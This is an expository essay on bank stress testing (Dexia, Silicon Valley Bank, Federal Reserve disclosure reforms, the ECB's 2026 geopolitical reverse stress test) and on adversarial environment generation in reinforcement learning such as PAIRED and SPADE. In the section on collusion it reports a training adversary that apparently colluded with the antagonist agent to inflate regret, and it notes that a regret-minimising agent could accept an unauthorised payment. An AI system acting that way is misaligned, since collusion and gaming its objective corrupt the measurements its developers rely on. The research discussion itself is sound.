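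Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, is a clearer example of a stress test leaving out a way that banks fail. In the European test of July 2011, its core capital ratio under the adverse scenario was 10.4%, more than twice the required 5%. By October it needed a rescue. Belgium bought its Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing. Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, which lenders stopped renewing as fears about government debt spread. A capital test assumes that a bank can stay open long enough for its loans to go bad, but Dexia ran short of cash first. A deeper recession in the same test would not have exposed the problem unless the models had also included lenders refusing to renew their funding.

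### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023 before ever taking the Federal Reserve's stress test. Congress and the Federal Reserve had loosened the rules in 2018 and 2019, so a bank of that size took the test only every other year, and a newly covered bank had time to prepare. Silicon Valley Bank would have taken its first test in 2024.

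Earlier participation would probably not have helped, because the main scenarios did not test for rising interest rates. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when rates were very low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond paying 1.5% is worth about a fifth less once new bonds pay 4%. In the main scenario for 2022, short-term rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell, as they usually do in a recession, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. Instead, the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero to more than 4.5% in less than a year. The 2023 scenario, published a month before the collapse, again had rates falling. The Federal Reserve did add an exploratory shock with higher inflation and rates that year, but applied it only to the trading portfolios of the very largest banks.

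Even a scenario of rising rates might have missed the danger at Silicon Valley Bank. By the end of 2022, the bank had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, against $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital as long as it didn't sell the bonds. Then its customers, most of whose deposits were above the limit for deposit insurance, withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for another $100 billion the next. To find this failure, a stress test would have had to combine higher rates with a run that forced the bank to sell its bonds, because either change alone would have looked much less dangerous.

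### Losses that banks pass to one another

Conventional tests usually examine each bank as if its response to trouble had no effect on the others. Suppose a bank sells €5 billion of bonds to raise cash and pushes their price down by 4%. Another bank that holds €25 billion of the same bonds loses €1 billion and may start selling too. A test that fixes bond prices in advance misses both the second bank's loss and its sale. A harsh scenario can include some of the fall in prices, but it cannot show which banks' reactions would make the fall worse.

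The Bank of England tried to observe such reactions directly in its system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024. About 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms described how they would respond to a market shock, then reconsidered in a second round after the Bank had worked out the combined effect of their responses. Some funds were counting on short-term loans that the banks said they would be unwilling to provide. Testing any one firm alone could not have revealed this mismatch, because each firm's plan was reasonable on its own assumptions. Such an exercise takes a lot of work and still depends on firms predicting their own behaviour correctly.

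### How banks adapt to the test

A test can also become less useful as banks learn to predict its results. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared successive US tests and found that a bank's projected losses in one year were closely correlated with those in the next. Stable results are to be expected if the banks' risks are stable, but a bank can also use them to infer which assets the test treats leniently, and buy more of those without becoming any safer.

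Banks may also make themselves look stronger for the date on which they are measured. *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett et al., 2020) found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than untested banks did in the quarter when the test began, and that the increase later reversed. The comparison with untested banks helps rule out a general seasonal pattern, but the tested banks are larger and may differ in other ways.

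European banks use their own models in stress tests and can change them. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) studied the European tests of 2014 and 2016. They calculated how much each bank's losses would have changed under the new scenario if the bank had kept its old model. The banks whose losses would have risen the most were the ones whose new models reduced losses the most. This pattern is hard to explain as ordinary technical improvement, which should not particularly favour the banks hit hardest by the new scenario.

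The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse found that the bank had failed its own tests of whether it could survive withdrawals, and had changed its assumptions to make the risk look smaller.

### Should supervisors publish their models?

US banks have argued for years that supervisors should publish the details of their stress tests, even though this could help banks adapt to them, and the banks have largely won. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve said that it would revise its test, and banking groups sued it the same month. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that its opaque models made the results volatile. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comment on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the scenarios for 2026. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, it proposed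 to publish material including equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them.

There is a good case for disclosing the models. The test determines how much capital a bank must hold, and a bank that cannot see the model has little chance of showing that the requirement is mistaken. In 2025 the Federal Reserve's test projected a fall of 1.8 percentage points in the banks' capital ratio, and the Fed attributed the mildness of this result partly to "unintended volatility" in its models, as reported in RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025). Outsiders with access to the equations might have found the cause. The bank associations quoted in the Financial Services Forum's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency* add that flaws in earlier tests discouraged some kinds of business, and that a clearer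 and more accurate test would help banks put their capital to better use. These associations have an interest in lower requirements, but a requirement that is wrong for a given kind of loan does distort lending.

Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, is the most prominent opponent of wider disclosure, which he argued against in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). He also voted against the board's decision in February 2026 to leave capital buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that had been through public comment. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he says that public comment makes the tests "stagnate" and that the freeze shows this is already happening, because the Federal Reserve had a new test for 2026 but would still use old results to set requirements.

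The history of OFHEO supports him to some extent. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013), in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, stress that the test Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed was fully disclosed. The law required OFHEO to publish every equation and parameter, so any material change had to go through a cumbersome official procedure. In their later paper, they call this one potential reason OFHEO never updated the model. Publication didn't prevent the failure, even though anyone could have checked the parameters against newer loans. But OFHEO could have published its model and still updated it, so the lesson is more about how hard the model was to change than about whether to keep it secret.

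Publishing scenarios early also gives banks time to rearrange their portfolios before the test. The Federal Reserve proposed its 2026 scenarios in October 2025 and measured the banks' capital at the end of December, which left them two months to do so. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that another board member, Lisa Cook, warned of this. Supporters of disclosure reply that bank examiners can watch for suspicious changes, as Hintze notes. A simpler remedy would be to measure the portfolios on a date before the scenarios become public. That would prevent last-minute changes, but it wouldn't stop a bank from studying the models and gradually moving into whatever risks they underestimate. The Federal Reserve used to caution that banks might also copy its models and end up sharing its mistakes.

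On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve Board adopted the reforms by six votes to one, with Barr voting against. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board will ask for public comment on the scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years. 鲍 adds in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the board will also seek comment on material changes to the models and that averaging will begin in 2028. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements and leave their overall level much the same.

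Averaging alone could produce a reduction of that size. If *x*(*t*) is a bank's result in year *t*, the change in its two-year average from one year to the next is

(*x*(*t*) + *x*(*t*−1))/2 − (*x*(*t*−1) + *x*(*t*−2))/2 = (*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t*−2))/2.

If the results vary at random around a steady level, averaging halves the typical change. But it also delays the full response to a real increase in risk. If a bank's projected loss jumped from 3% to 6% of its weighted assets, its requirement would at first be based on 4.5%.

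Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a former Federal Reserve official, goes further than Barr. He would stop using the test to set capital requirements and use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions, 鲍 reports. This would remove much of the incentive to game the test and make it easier to try unusual scenarios, but it would also remove the automatic link to capital that forces banks to act on the result. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the same test is supposed to set requirements, which calls for stable and predictable rules, and find unknown weaknesses, which calls for the freedom to try something new each year.

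### Five blind spots

The failures above fall into five types, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Blind spot | Mechanism | Example | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scenario | The test tries a condition that is too mild or moves in the wrong direction | House prices in OFHEO's test; falling interest rates before Silicon Valley Bank's collapse | A wider search over scenarios |
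| Stale model | The link between conditions and losses has changed since the supervisor estimated it | OFHEO's default model | Regular comparison of forecasts with recent losses |
| Missing channel | The bank fails in a way that the model leaves out | Dexia's loss of short-term funding | Adding withdrawals and forced sales to the model |
| Missing feedback | One institution's response harms others | Banks selling the same bonds | Testing institutions together |
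| Adaptation to the test | The bank improves its result without reducing its risk | European banks' model changes between 2014 and 2016 | Unannounced changes to the test and independent models |

Only the first of these is mainly a problem of choosing conditions. A supervisor who ran thousands of recessions through OFHEO's model of mortgage defaults would still have underestimated the losses in each one. The model used to test Dexia did not include its lenders, so it could not have shown them withdrawing their funding in any recession, however deep.

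## What does a reverse stress test do, and what happened when the ECB ran one?

A reverse stress test of a bank starts from the damage and works backward to what could cause it. This means nobody has to guess whether interest rates will rise or fall, which the Federal Reserve got wrong before Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, had 110 of them run such a test on themselves. The banks found a much wider range of crises than one common scenario could cover. But each bank searched with its own model, and the results gave the ECB reason to doubt some of those models.

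### From a supervisory rule to a search problem

Bank supervisors adopted the method after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, recommended that banks start from an outcome such as insolvency and ask what events could lead to it. The purpose was to "uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks", according to a passage quoted in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026).

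From the end of 2010, the UK's Financial Services Authority required reverse stress tests, in which a firm had to work out what would make its business plan unviable. The authority noted in its guidance that this could happen well before the firm ran out of capital, because others might refuse to deal with it. Dexia failed in much this way in 2011. European supervisors issued guidelines on reverse stress tests in 2010, and the European Banking Authority revised them in 2018.

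A bank can meet such rules with a meeting at which managers think of something terrible and estimate what it would cost. The trouble is that it is easy to think of something terrible. An asteroid would ruin any bank, and knowing this helps nobody. For the result to be useful, the scenario has to be plausible as well as damaging, and researchers have therefore treated the reverse stress test as an optimisation problem. Write *s* for a scenario, *p*(*s*) for how likely it is and *L*(*s*) for the loss it causes. Then

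maximise *p*(*s*) among all scenarios with *L*(*s*) ≥ *ℓ*,

where *ℓ* is the loss that the supervisor has fixed. Engineers who look for the most likely failure of a car or an aircraft solve the same problem.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank loses 3*x* + 4*y* billion euros in a year, where *x* is the rise in energy prices and *y* is the fall in exports, both measured in standard deviations. A value of 1 or more occurs about one year in six, and a value of 3 or more about one year in 740. The supervisor wants to find the most likely scenario in which the bank loses €10 billion.

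If *x* and *y* are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the probability density of a scenario is proportional to exp(−(*x*² + *y*²)/2), which falls with distance from the point where both shocks are zero. The most likely scenario is therefore the point on the line 3*x* + 4*y* = 10 closest to zero. The shortest path from zero to the line meets it at a right angle, in the direction (3, 4), so the scenario has the form (3*t*, 4*t*). Its loss is 9*t* + 16*t*, which equals 10 when *t* = 0.4. This gives *x* = 1.2 and *y* = 1.6, two standard deviations from zero.

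The loss has a standard deviation of €5 billion (√(3² + 4²) = 5), so €10 billion is two standard deviations above the average. The probability of losing €10 billion or more is therefore 2.3%.

Energy shocks and falling exports may well come together, however. If their correlation is *ρ*, the most likely scenario becomes

*x* = 10(3 + 4*ρ*)/(25 + 24*ρ*) and *y* = 10(4 + 3*ρ*)/(25 + 24*ρ*),

and the standard deviation of the loss becomes √(25 + 24*ρ*). The table shows the results for three correlations. It also includes the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal.

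| Assumption about the shocks | Most likely scenario (*x*, *y*) | Probability of losing €10 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.3% |
| Normal, correlation 0.5 | (1.35, 1.49) | 5.0% |
| Normal, correlation −0.5 | (0.77, 1.92) | 0.3% |
| Laplace, independent | (0, 2.5) | 2.8% |

The bank's loans are the same in every row, so the 18-fold variation in probability comes entirely from the assumption about the world. The last row has almost the same probability as the first but a very different scenario. Under the Laplace distribution, density falls with |*x*| + |*y*| instead of with the sum of squares, so the most likely way to lose €10 billion is a single large shock to whichever variable does more damage. A bank that relied on the last row would therefore prepare for a collapse in exports, while the first row would lead it to prepare for moderate shocks to both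 variables.

Assumptions about rare events matter even more for larger losses. For a loss of €20 billion, assuming independent normal shocks gives the scenario (2.4, 3.2) and a probability of 0.003%. Assuming a common fat-tailed alternative, the Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variances, gives the same scenario but a probability of 0.3%, about a hundred times as high. A bank has data from only a few crises, so it would struggle to tell which distribution is right.

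The most likely scenario may be only modestly more likely than others that cause the same loss. With independent normal shocks, the scenarios (2.0, 1.0) and (0.4, 2.2) also cost the bank €10 billion, and each has 61% of the density of the most likely one, (1.2, 1.6). The first is mostly an energy crisis and the second is almost entirely an export crisis, so it would be a mistake to plan for (1.2, 1.6) alone.

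### From trading portfolios to loans

Hurlin and colleagues credit two 2015 papers, one by Paul Glasserman and colleagues and one by Kopeliovich and colleagues, with doing much to establish this formulation. Glasserman's group also proposed a method that doesn't require choosing a distribution such as the normal. It starts from the observed data and adjusts the weight of each observation until the losses are as large as required. Later work allowed for skewed and fat-tailed distributions, and for cases with several separate scenarios that are each the most likely among similar scenarios. Pesenti and colleagues (2019) instead looked for the smallest change to the probabilities that would breach a risk limit. This shows how fragile a model is but may not produce a scenario that a manager could plan for.

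Most of this research dealt with portfolios of traded assets, where a shock leads almost directly to a loss. Hurlin and colleagues propose a version for company loans and geopolitical risk. Their scenarios combine economic variables with an index of geopolitical tension. Each scenario changes the chance that borrowers default and the share of the money that the bank fails to recover, with effects that vary by sector. The model also allows many borrowers to default together. It calculates the bank's capital ratio from the resulting loss, and the search returns the most probable scenario that pushes the ratio below a threshold. The search also returns scenarios that are nearly as probable, including any that describe different events.

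The ratio falls when losses reduce capital, and also when the remaining loans become riskier and so count for more in risk-weighted assets. The invented bank from the previous section has €12 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so it has to lose €3 billion for its ratio to fall from 12% to 9%. If its risk-weighted assets grow to €110 billion at the same time, a loss of €2.1 billion is enough.

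Hurlin and colleagues' framework sets the threshold incorrectly. They want to match the ECB's target, a fall of three percentage points, but their formula subtracts only 3% of the starting ratio. For this bank, the threshold would be 11.64% instead of 9%, and the search would return a far milder crisis than the ECB intended. This is easy to correct. A harder problem is that wars and blockades don't vary smoothly. swissQuant, a company that sells risk models, notes in *Geopolitical Risk Stress Testing* that the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for oil from the Persian Gulf, either closes or doesn't. A search over a smooth index might return a moderate level of tension when the danger is one of a few distinct events. An analyst could address this by running a separate search for each event.

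### The ECB's exercise

The ECB announced its test in December 2025. It gave the banks a target but no scenario. Each bank had to design a geopolitical crisis that would lower its CET1 ratio, the core capital measure explained in the previous section, by at least three percentage points (300 basis points). A fall from 12% to 9%, for example, would meet the target.

The ECB based its target, a fall in capital of 300 basis points, on historical data. According to its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), in years when a national banking sector in the EU lost capital, the median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points. The data cover the past 15 to 20 years, including the global financial crisis and the euro area's debt crisis. The target is therefore somewhat worse than a typical bad year. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger fall.

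This makes the exercise milder than the reverse stress tests in the Basel and UK texts, which start from the bank's failure. A bank that falls from 12% to 9% is still at twice the international minimum of 4.5%. The ECB learned what would badly hurt each bank, which may differ from what would make it fail. But a common target let the ECB compare how large a shock each bank needed to reach it.

The banks used their own models. They could let their balance sheets change during the crisis, which the regular European test forbids, and could assume that central banks would change interest rates. They could count on government support only if it had already been approved. Buch (2025), who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, explains in *Stress tests in uncertain times* why such support is a problem for banks' models. Few loans went bad during the pandemic and the energy crisis because governments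 absorbed much of the damage. A model estimated on those years may predict that a severe recession does little harm to borrowers.

To limit the extra work, the ECB let this test replace the reverse stress test that banks would otherwise have submitted that year as part of their internal capital planning.

### What the banks came up with

The banks' scenarios started from military conflicts, disrupted supply chains, energy shortages, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks, often several at once. Many banks mentioned an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a trade conflict between China and the United States, or tensions in the Taiwan Strait. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East that closed the Strait of Hormuz.

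The crises differed as much economically as politically. In some, output and prices both weakened, while in others inflation rose during the recession. Interest rates rose in some and fell in others. Bad loans often caused the loss of capital, but where rates fell, many banks lost a good deal of capital because they earned less interest on lending. Banks with large trading businesses lost fees and trading income.

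Cyberattacks were by far the most common operational threat. Of the 110 banks, 86 listed them and 57 ranked them first. But the 300-point target covered only financial risks, so banks did not have to estimate how much capital they would lose in an attack on their own systems.

The ECB asked each bank for the scenario most relevant and material to it, and states that this need not be the likeliest. A bank therefore did not have to show that its scenario was the most probable one that would do that much damage, so the exercise also differed slightly from the optimisation described above.

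### What the ECB criticised

Some banks needed far larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB compared each bank's shocks with the historical record. When the shocks were beyond what is statistically plausible, the ECB reasoned that the bank might have little risk, or that its model might not be sensitive enough to adverse conditions.

The worked example shows why the scenario alone can't settle this. Suppose the bank's true loss is 3*x* + 4*y*, but its model halves every sensitivity, giving 1.5*x* + 2*y*. A search through this model for a loss of €10 billion returns (2.4, 3.2), four standard deviations out, with a probability of 0.003%. A bank that really has half the risk would report the same scenario, but the first bank would lose €20 billion in it. To tell the two apart, a supervisor needs other evidence, such as what similar loans lost in earlier crises, or what happens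 when the bank runs a milder scenario that a competitor with similar customers found.

The historical comparison is also limited because the ECB made it for one variable at a time. Two shocks can each look unremarkable and still be very unlikely to occur together, so the comparison would not reveal a scenario in which an implausible combination caused the damage.

Other faults were more obvious. Some banks projected that loan losses would fall during the crisis instead of rising. Some projections did not clearly connect the crisis to the loans that geopolitical events would hit hardest. Some banks also expected to keep expanding their lending through a severe downturn, which would support their projected income.

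The ECB found that many banks' projections linked capital and liquidity only weakly. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it would expect to lose in 30 days of stress, and the minimum is 100%. Over the year of the crisis, the median projected ratio fell from 186% to 163%, and several banks projected no meaningful liquidity strain despite the large loss of capital. This may be right for a bank that starts with plenty of capital and has insured depositors, but a model that treats the loss of capital and the loss of funding separately can't reproduce failures like those of Dexia and Silicon Valley Bank. Some banks also projected little or no change in their foreign-currency liquidity, even though a geopolitical crisis could easily make dollars hard to borrow.

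The banks then had to say how they would rescue themselves. Their plans mostly looked sensible individually, but banks often chose the same measures. 59% would suspend or cut dividends, 40% would sell loans or other assets, and 22% would issue shares or otherwise raise capital. If many banks try to sell loans in the same month, some may find no buyer. New shares are also hard to sell in a crisis, and the ECB found that some banks assumed ambitious prices for both loans and shares. Half of the banks planned to reduce or stop new business, and 47% planned to tighten their lending standards. This would make each bank safer, but if they all did it, their customers would find it harder to borrow and the recession would probably deepen. No bank could easily include this in its own scenario because it didn't know what the others were planning, and the ECB could see the pattern only because it had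 all 110 plans.

### Did the test miss the crisis?

The exercise had an unplanned trial in late February 2026, when the Strait of Hormuz closed less than three months after the ECB had set the banks their task. *Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026), a feature for the trade publication Risk.net, reports that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs, and its headline criticises the test for missing the strait.

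The criticism is partly unfair. The ECB did not ask for forecasts, and a bank whose customers depend on exports to the United States may have had good reason to study tariffs. A scenario can also be useful when the shock happens somewhere else. A bank that had studied the loss of a different energy supply would have learned much of what it needed to know about its borrowers in industry and transport.

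The ECB's figure of a quarter is not enough to dismiss the criticism either. The banks' submissions were due by the middle of 2026, according to *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks* by FIS, which sells software to banks. Some of the banks that named the strait may therefore have added it after it closed. Only drafts from before late February could show how many thought of it unprompted. A bank left to choose its own crisis does seem likely to choose the one in the news, which was tariffs in 2025 and the strait in the spring of 2026.

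Andreas Grünbichler (2026) makes a different objection in the Risk.net comment *The ECB’s geopolitical stress test needs a price*. Grünbichler calls the design elegant but argues that only a market could determine what insurance against geopolitical losses should cost, and no such market exists. A bank that has found a way to lose three points of capital still doesn't know whether to spend €1 million or €100 million on protection, because this depends on how likely the loss is. A market price would help, but it would overstate the probability of a loss by some unknown amount, because investors charge extra for bearing losses that arrive when everybody else is losing money.

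Buch also starts from the lack of probabilities but takes a more favourable view of reverse stress testing. She thinks that much of today's uncertainty is "radical", meaning that nobody can sensibly assign probabilities to what might happen. In that case, neither a historical model nor one official scenario can cover the possibilities, and supervisors do better to ask what would hurt each bank. She sees the method as an addition to the common test, useful for finding weaknesses specific to one bank and for questioning its assumptions. When it announced the results, the ECB (2026) also emphasised how well banks can analyse geopolitical risk rather than measuring their losses.

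This is a good defence of the exercise as a way to make banks think, but a weaker defence of the scenarios themselves. Unless someone can say how probable a scenario is, nobody can confirm that a bank found its most plausible danger, and a careless search may look much like a careful one.

### The limits of a bank's own search

The reverse test largely removed the danger that one badly chosen scenario would mislead everybody. It also changed the incentive to cheat. In a conventional test, a bank gains by understating its losses. In the reverse test, the ECB fixed the loss, so a bank could only make the crisis look unlikely or choose one for which it had a good plan. Banks also had less reason to do this, because the ECB had said the results would not change the extra capital it expects banks to hold on the basis of stress tests. Poor work could still count against a bank in the ECB's assessment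 of its governance, which could raise its capital requirement.

The models remained a problem, because a bank can only find dangers that its model contains. Suppose the bank in the worked example has left out a third shock, *z*, which represents lenders refusing to renew their funding. This shock is independent of the other two, and the true loss is 3*x* + 4*y* + 5*z*. The bank's search still returns (1.2, 1.6) and a probability of 2.3%. The most likely way to lose €10 billion is now (0.6, 0.8, 1.0), a combination of three shocks that are each milder than either shock the bank reported. The probability of losing at least that much is 7.9%, more than three times the bank's estimate.

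As with Dexia, a longer search wouldn't help, because the model has no *z* to vary. Someone has to suggest the missing variable, and the bank's own staff are badly placed to do so if they built the model and have never seen lenders withdraw their funding. The ECB's supervisors are better placed because they know how other banks have failed. They used that knowledge to criticise the banks' results, but they could also have used it earlier, by running their own search on each bank with funding and forced sales included and comparing the results with the bank's own.

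## How does reinforcement learning build environments that expose an agent's weaknesses?

A bank's reverse stress test searches a model of the bank, so it misses any danger the model leaves out. An evaluator of an AI agent can run the agent itself. But a search for failures alone may settle on conditions in which every agent would fail, which tell the evaluator nothing about the one being tested. Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem when they began to generate training environments automatically, and they solved much of it by rewarding the generator for the gap between two agents' performance instead of for failure alone.

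### Three ways to choose an environment

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that determines its actions) to earn more reward. What it learns depends heavily on the environments it trains in. For example, an agent trained only in open rooms may be unable to navigate a maze.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways to generate environments. The first generates them at random. The second uses an adversary, a program that learns to build environments in which the agent gets as little reward as possible. The third uses an adversary that maximises regret, the gap between the agent's reward in an environment and the reward the best available policy could have obtained there. Nobody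 knows the best policy for a newly built environment, so a second agent serves as the reference.

Invented scores for three mazes show the difference.

| Maze | Tested agent | Reference agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: a wall surrounds the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The reward-minimising adversary picks the impossible maze, because no score is lower than 0, while the regret-maximising adversary picks the hard one. A random generator choosing among the three mazes would pick each equally often, but one that scattered blocks on an empty grid would hardly ever produce the walls and corridors of the hard maze.

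In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for making decisions under uncertainty, which is to minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available result. Suppose policy A earns 0 in both of two environments, while policy B earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. A has the better worst case, but its worst regret is 100 and B's is only 1, so B is the choice under Savage's rule. Whether B is better depends on what the −1 stands for. If it stands for an unauthorised payment, the developer has to make the penalty much larger, or an agent that minimises regret will accept the payment as a small loss in return for a good result.

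### How PAIRED works

Dennis and colleagues called their regret-based algorithm PAIRED, for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It trains three programs together: the protagonist, which is the agent the developer wants to improve; the antagonist, which is the reference agent; and the adversary, which builds the environments. Each round has four steps.

1. The adversary builds an environment. For a maze, it places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
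2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt this environment several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. It adjusts the protagonist to lower the regret, and the antagonist and the adversary to raise it.

If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary gains most from the easiest environment that the protagonist fails. Suppose the protagonist earns 0 in both a short maze and a long one, while the antagonist earns 0.9 in the short maze and 0.6 in the long one. The short maze then has the higher regret. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to build something harder, so the difficulty rises with the protagonist's ability.

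Dennis and colleagues found that comparing the antagonist's best run with the protagonist's average made the regret estimate less noisy, but it also overstates the gap between them. If two identical agents each solve a maze half the time and get four attempts, the antagonist has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, so the estimated regret averages 0.44 even though neither agent is better. The best run is still good evidence that the maze can be solved, which is what an evaluator needs from it.

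Agents trained with PAIRED solved the human-designed mazes Labyrinth and Maze in 40% and 18% of trials, respectively. Agents trained against a reward-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random environments solved neither. In another experiment, adversaries pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. After the researchers lifted a temporary cap on the adversaries' strength, the reward-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

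### From mazes to websites

In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), Gur, Jaques and colleagues had an adversary assemble websites from 40 ready-made parts. The agent had to fill in or select something in 26 of these, such as a text box for a departure airport. The other 14, such as a product carousel, were mostly distractions.

The original PAIRED failed to learn here because both agents did about equally badly early in training, so the regret was close to zero and didn't distinguish useful websites from useless ones. Gur and colleagues made two changes. They treated whichever agent did better on a website as the reference, and they penalised the adversary for adding parts while the agents were still failing. With both changes, the agents completed more than 80% of the easiest tasks, which included logging in, booking a flight and entering an address,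 on test websites they had never seen. An evaluator could not use the first change, because it would also reward the adversary for conditions in which the tested agent does better than the reference.

These systems are now mainly of historical interest. The methods that overtook PAIRED do not use a learned adversary. Prioritized Level Replay generates environments at random, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. Its successor, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies regret to a safety problem, the risk that an agent learns a goal other than the intended one. Researchers are still looking for better ways to estimate regret, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

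### Instability, stalled learning and collusion

PAIRED's adversary is hard to train because it must set more than 169 values to specify a maze before it receives any reward, and the two agents that determine the reward keep changing. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found that the adversary often settled on a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing game, it found tracks early on that defeated the protagonist, which never recovered. The tracks then became simpler, but the antagonist kept winning, and after five million steps the protagonist still could not drive around a plain circular track.

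Across 12 test mazes, agents trained with the original PAIRED solved 24% on average, compared with 64% for an improved version of Prioritized Level Replay. Mediratta and colleagues raised PAIRED's average to 59% by rewarding all three programs for varied behaviour and training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. The regret objective was therefore sound enough, and much of PAIRED's poor performance came from how the adversary learned.

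Even a perfect adversary could keep choosing environments from which the agent can learn nothing more. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with the goal at the left or right end and no clue as to which. The agent earns 1 for the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. It can only guess, which earns 0 on average, while a policy that always turned the correct way for that maze would earn 1. The regret is therefore 1, and training cannot reduce it. If regret in every ordinary maze is at most 0.9, the adversary will end up offering only T-shaped mazes, and the agent will stop learning to solve the others.

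Beukman and colleagues showed how training on the highest-regret environments can fail, using a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. In some rounds the agent could see which one it was, and in others it had to guess. Regret was highest in the guessing rounds, so training consisted almost entirely of those, and the agent then failed even when it could see the answer. Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains on the highest-regret environments for a while, then sets them aside and searches among environments that the agent can tell apart from them. They designed their experiments to bring out the problem, and acknowledge that it has not been a major one in many earlier benchmarks.

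The adversary can also collude with the antagonist, since both gain when the protagonist does relatively badly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, reports that this seemed to happen in a robotics task where the adversary could change the forces on the robot as it moved. The adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart, pushing the protagonist harder and making the task easier for the antagonist. The researchers never fully established how, but the agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's position revealed which one was in control. The measured regret was then high because the two agents no longer faced the same task.

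### Language models that write environments

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces automatic environment design for language models back to PAIRED and its regret formula. The big change since then is that a language model can write a whole environment as a program, whereas PAIRED's adversary could only set the values its developers had left open.

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a single model both writes environments and learns to solve them. For practice with tools, it writes simulated tools, a database that they change, three to five user instructions, and a check on the database for each instruction. It also writes a hint, in this case a step-by-step plan without the exact inputs. The model then attempts the task 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and regret is the difference between the two average rewards. The hinted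 model replaces the antagonist. High regret marks a task that is possible but not yet mastered. If regret is low, high rewards mean that the model has mastered the task, and low rewards suggest that the task is too hard or broken.

A 30-billion-parameter model trained on games generated this way scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning than the same model trained on the best fixed set of environments. Regret accounts for only part of this gain, because it made up 40% of the reward for designing an environment. The other 60% favoured tasks that the model solved about half the time. Training on generated tool-use environments raised the model's scores on two benchmarks by 5.7 and 13.9 points over its untrained version, but Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a fixed set of tool-use environments.

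In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a model receives summaries of its own failures after each stage of training and proposes the settings for the next stage. In a simple grid world, a 4-billion-parameter model designed better training environments than much larger commercial models did, which suggests knowing how an agent has failed can matter more than general ability.

Both systems are designed to make agents more capable, not to find unsafe actions. But SPADE shows a problem that could also affect an evaluator who uses a language model to invent test conditions. When the designer had no outside documents to draw on, its environments became almost identical. They scored 0.04 on a diversity measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.68 when each new environment started from a sample of text. For the refund agent, that text could come from real emails and incident reports.

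### Testing an agent that no longer learns

Training can include useless environments as long as the agent improves, but an evaluator who reports a failure must be able to justify the condition that produced it.

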